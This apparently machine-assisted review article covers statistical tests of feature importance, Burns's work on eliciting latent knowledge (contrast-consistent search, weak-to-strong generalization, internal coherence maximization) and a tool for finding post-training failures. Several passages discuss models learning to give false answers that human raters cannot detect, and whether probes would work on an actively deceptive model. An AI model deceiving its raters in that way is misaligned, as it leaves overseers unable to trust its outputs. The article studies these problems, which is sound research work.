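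The other paper, *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024), criticizes the earlier tests for treating features as parts of the raw input. A radiologist may want to know whether a prediction depended on the size of a lung nodule, and can't learn that from a list of important pixels. Teneggi and Sulam therefore test concepts that the user names in words. They measure how strongly each concept is present in the classifier's internal representation of an image, and compare the classifier's outputs with and without that concept fixed at its observed level. They draw substitute representations instead of images, so they don't need an inpainting model. But they need access to the internal representation, so the method no longer treats the classifier as a black box.

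Their procedure also controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests, which the IRT's uncorrected procedure does not guarantee. Each test starts with a notional wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis on each new sample. If the null hypothesis is true, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With 14 concepts and a target FDR of 0.05, the first discovery requires a wealth of 280, the second 140, and so on. A concept that reaches its threshold sooner also ranks as more important.

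On photographs of birds, the selected concepts agreed closely with human annotations, scoring 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But the annotations record what is visible in a photograph, which may differ from what the classifier used. Teneggi and Sulam also used the annotations as the test's input, so the agreement partly results from the experiment's design.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a separate paper by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), supports the basic decision to query the model on altered inputs. It covers scores, such as SHAP values, that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs. The paper proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, no rule based on these scores alone can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to small changes in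 a feature. This is because the scores also depend on the model's behaviour far from the input, so two models can have the same scores but behave differently near it.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that direct queries can answer such questions, but the number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a change of 1% in the output when a feature changes by up to 5%. By their formula, five random queries detect the effect of a single feature with a probability above 90%, but detecting the effect of ten features varied together takes about 20,000. Their null hypothesis is that the output doesn't change at all within the range, so the test needs no counterfactual distribution, but even a tiny effect makes the hypothesis false.

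Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, keep the existing importance scores and test the ranking they produce. Their methods guarantee with high probability that the top-ranked features are correct despite random sampling. This addresses the winner's curse that Burns and colleagues complained about, but not the objection that a stable score may measure the wrong thing.

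### Tests for language models

A language model that generates text can give different answers to the same prompt, so a change in the answer after a change in the prompt may be due to chance. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) therefore compare distributions of answers. They replace one token (a word or part of a word) with one of its nearest neighbours in a numerical map of word meanings. They sample several answers to each version of the prompt and measure how similar the answers are in meaning. The null hypothesis is that the replacement leaves the distribution of answers unchanged.

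Because the answers vary, comparing distributions makes sense even for a single fixed prompt. But as with tests of conditional independence, nearly every token could become significant with enough samples, so Rauba and colleagues report the size of the effect as well as a p-value. The result also depends on the substitute. Replacing "excellent" with "superb" may not change the answers even if the model relied heavily on the word, so the test measures sensitivity to small changes in wording and can miss the importance of the word's meaning.

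Rauba and colleagues average their p-values over several neighbours and over repeated occurrences of a token, but an average of valid p-values isn't always a valid p-value. Teneggi and colleagues double the average in their combined test, which makes it valid. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison for any change to the input, so a user could test the effect of rewriting a whole sentence.

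*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies the knockoff filter inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, most of them inactive at any given time. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 components from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested which were associated with the sentiment of film reviews. At a target FDR of 0.1, the filter selected 129 of the 512.

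The response in this test is the human label on each review, so a selected component carries information about sentiment, which the model may not use in its output. The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to match the joint distribution of the components. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which is a rough fit for components that are often exactly zero. A test can miss a relevant component because it lacks power, so the paper isn't justified in concluding that the other 75% carry no relevant signal.

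## From this paper to Burns's work on latent knowledge

The hypothesis-testing paper was one of Burns's first, and Burns became known for later work on a different question. A database of computer-science authors lists 13 publications by Burns from 2019 to 2026, counting the paper's preprint and final version separately. Six are from 2021. One of these examined the limits of a technique for making trained classifiers more robust, and most of the others were datasets and benchmarks, including MMLU, which tests knowledge across many academic subjects, and MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The selected papers on Burns's homepage include those two benchmarks and the later work on latent knowledge and weak-to-strong generalization, but not the 2020 hypothesis-testing paper.

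Burns went from Columbia to the University of California, Berkeley, then to OpenAI and Anthropic. The most recent paper, *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), lists Anthropic as Burns's affiliation in February 2026. In April the US Commerce Department chose Burns to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, then reversed the decision. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House realized only after the selection that Burns had worked for Anthropic, with which it was in a legal dispute. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* says Burns held the post for four days, while Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that Burns was still being onboarded. Burns's homepage lists no current employer.

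### Eliciting latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally, whether or not it appears in the model's output. Eliciting latent knowledge means finding a reliable way to extract it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) begins with reasons why the output may be false even when the model represents the truth. A model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions. If developers reward answers that look true to raters, the model may learn to give false answers that the raters can't detect.

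Burns avoids human labels because of this limit on human raters. Suppose a language model became so good at predicting news articles from their dates that it could predict next year's news. Nobody could check its claims, so human feedback would either train it to repeat what people already believe or restrict it to claims that people can assess. A method without labels treats questions people can answer the same way as questions they can't. Burns therefore argues that success on the answerable questions is some evidence about the others, though future models may represent the two differently. The method also doesn't use the model's own answers, because a pretrained language model mostly predicts what a person would write.

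### Contrast-consistent search

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it twice, once followed by "Yes" ($x^+$) and once by "No" ($x^-$). Without changing the language model, CCS runs it on both texts and records its activations, the numbers the network computes internally, at the last token of each.

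The two texts differ in their last word, and they also differ in that one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the last word, CCS averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts the result from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. A probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, turns each adjusted vector $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a probability that the text is true:

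$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b),$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to minimize the average over all questions of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is zero when at least one of them is 0. Some values for a single question:

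| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for every text if there were no confidence term, or by classifying every text as false if there were no consistency term. To answer a question, CCS averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. For the first row, this average is 0.85, which means yes.

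The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns, Ye and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test set and kept the higher accuracy. This uses the labels to make one binary choice and ensures that CCS can't score below 50%, an advantage competing methods don't have. They point out that conjunctions could identify the "true" end without labels, because joining a true claim and a false one with "and" makes a false claim, even if we don't know which is which.

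In tests on six models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly, without worked examples. The researchers also adjusted the zero-shot cut-off so that the model gave each of the two answers equally often. Both averages leave out one model, T0, whose training data included nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and that probe. Most of the gain came from T5, whose accuracy rose from 58.8% with zero-shot prompting to 71.5% with CCS. The other four models gained less than 2 points on average, and one of them, RoBERTa, lost about 2.

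Another experiment comes closer to finding knowledge that a model has but that doesn't appear in its output. Burns, Ye and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, so that a model imitating its context would answer that one wrongly too. The zero-shot accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS was evidently doing more than reading off the answer the model was about to give. But the misleading questions had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes largely from UnifiedQA.

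### How the two papers compare

| | Hypothesis tests (2020) | CCS (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What influenced this prediction? | What does the model represent as true? |
| Access needed | Inputs and outputs | Internal activations |
| Pair compared | Original and counterfactual input | Statement and negation |
| Error guarantee | A bound on the FDR, under stated conditions | None |

Both methods compare two inputs that should differ in only one respect, and both can go wrong if the inputs also differ in another, such as the badly filled sky in the airship photograph or the last word of the CCS texts. CCS can subtract the difference due to the last word because it is much the same in every pair, but an inpainting model's mistakes vary from one picture to the next.

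The papers differ most in how they handle errors. CCS's accuracy can be measured only on benchmarks with known answers. Unlike the tests of Burns, Thomason and Tansey, it has no bound on its errors when the answers are unknown. It also has no null hypothesis that a user could test before relying on its answers, such as "this probe has found nothing related to truth".

Both papers give reasons to distrust human judgement as the measure of success. The 2020 paper uses its impala photograph to warn against judging explanations by eye, and the 2022 paper is motivated by the concern that people will approve errors they can't detect.

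Burns's own account of how CCS developed doesn't mention hypothesis testing, so the similarity between the two papers doesn't show that the first influenced the second. Burns began with an intuition that a model's representation of truth should be findable without labels, and for some time the experiments showed nothing. The first version to work split the activations along the direction in which they varied most. A later version no longer depended on how large the variation was. Burns came to see the method as a search for consistency, and arrived at the CCS loss, only after these versions.

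### Knowledge or some other feature

The main criticism of CCS is that it may find something other than the model's knowledge. For any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question mentions an animal, a probe could give $p(x^+) = 1$ and $p(x^-) = 0$ for questions with the property, and the reverse for the rest. Its loss would be zero even though its answers had nothing to do with truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency structure. For $n$ questions there are $2^n$ such divisions, and which one a probe finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

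The same paper found that CCS did no better than other unsupervised methods of clustering activations. This suggests that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the pairs of statements and that the consistency loss adds little. The results of Burns, Ye and colleagues also suggest this, since they could often separate true statements from false ones using only the direction of greatest variation in slightly modified activations.

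Burns has acknowledged that the truth-like feature in current models may amount to "what a human would say is true", and that the 2022 experiments don't show that CCS could separate this from what a model itself holds to be true. Burns suggested separating them with questions too hard for people. A feature that tracks human opinion should give probabilities near 50% on these questions, while one that tracks the model's own knowledge should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. Nobody has shown that a model has only a few truth-like features, as this plan assumes. Burns also said that CCS sometimes performs at chance, and that the results don't show it would work on an actively deceptive model.

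### Weak labels and self-generated labels

Burns's next paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), written at OpenAI, addressed the same problem but allowed flawed labels. A weak model labels the data and a stronger model trains on those labels, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. The strong model could copy the weak model's mistakes or outperform it. When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded confidence, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later derived bounds on the strong model's error. These bounds imply that the weak model must itself generalize well and be well calibrated, and that too much training on its labels leads the strong model to overfit them.

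*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025), on which Burns is the eleventh of 15 authors, went back to using no labels. Its algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from all the others. Simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right, exclude trivial solutions like calling everything true. The model then trains on the resulting labels. ICM relies on the model's output probabilities, which CCS was designed not to rely on.

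On tests of truthfulness and mathematics, ICM performed as well as training on correct labels. It was also 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which on average scored about as well as one trained with human labels. They describe the experiments in the 2022 paper as "simple toy settings". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains ICM's success as a form of regularization, in which the pretrained model's prior rules out labellings that would merely fit a few examples.

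ICM can only elicit a concept that is already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one containing the word "sun". The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

A harder case arises when the wanted concept is present but another is more prominent. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and related methods on political statements that could be sorted by truth or by political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning, even though the prompt asked about truth. When the researchers mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer, the methods' predictions were often as confident for the opinions as for the mathematics.

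They also varied the proportion of correct examples in the training data, and performance often fell when that proportion was far from half. For CCS, the subtraction step is a likely reason. If the right answer is always "yes", every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. Burns, Ye and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so this problem did not appear in their results.

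Adding labelled easy questions or combining several probes sometimes helped, but no technique was reliable on all three challenges. Canavan and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence about ICM, because they used a substitute that takes less compute and often produces labels of similar accuracy. They warn that a failure may go unnoticed in practice, because people will use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

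### A return to black-box queries

*Chunky Post-Training*, on which Burns is the fifth of six authors, is closer in method to the 2020 paper. It studies unintended behaviors that models pick up in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejects the claim that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gives 13 as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues attribute such failures to accidental patterns in the training data, such as a style of question that usually came with a false claim.

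Their search tool, SURF, needs only a model's outputs. It combines attributes such as "asks for a yes-or-no answer" into prompts, has another model score the responses for a chosen kind of failure, and then favours the attributes from the worst cases. Typically, 15 searches run in parallel, each generating 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds and keeping the highest scores.

Picking the top scores from so many risks the winner's curse, a problem the 2020 paper identifies in older methods. Murray and colleagues guard against it by rewording each of the top 45 prompts in 20 ways and drawing 100 new responses to each version. Outside mathematics, the failures generally recurred in tens of percent of the responses, so they weren't just due to chance. However, SURF doesn't control the FDR, and an attribute that often accompanies a failure need not be its cause. For Tülu 3, an open model,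 Murray and colleagues use a second tool to look for the cause in the published training data. For the commercial models, they say they can't directly observe which features of a prompt triggered the behaviour.
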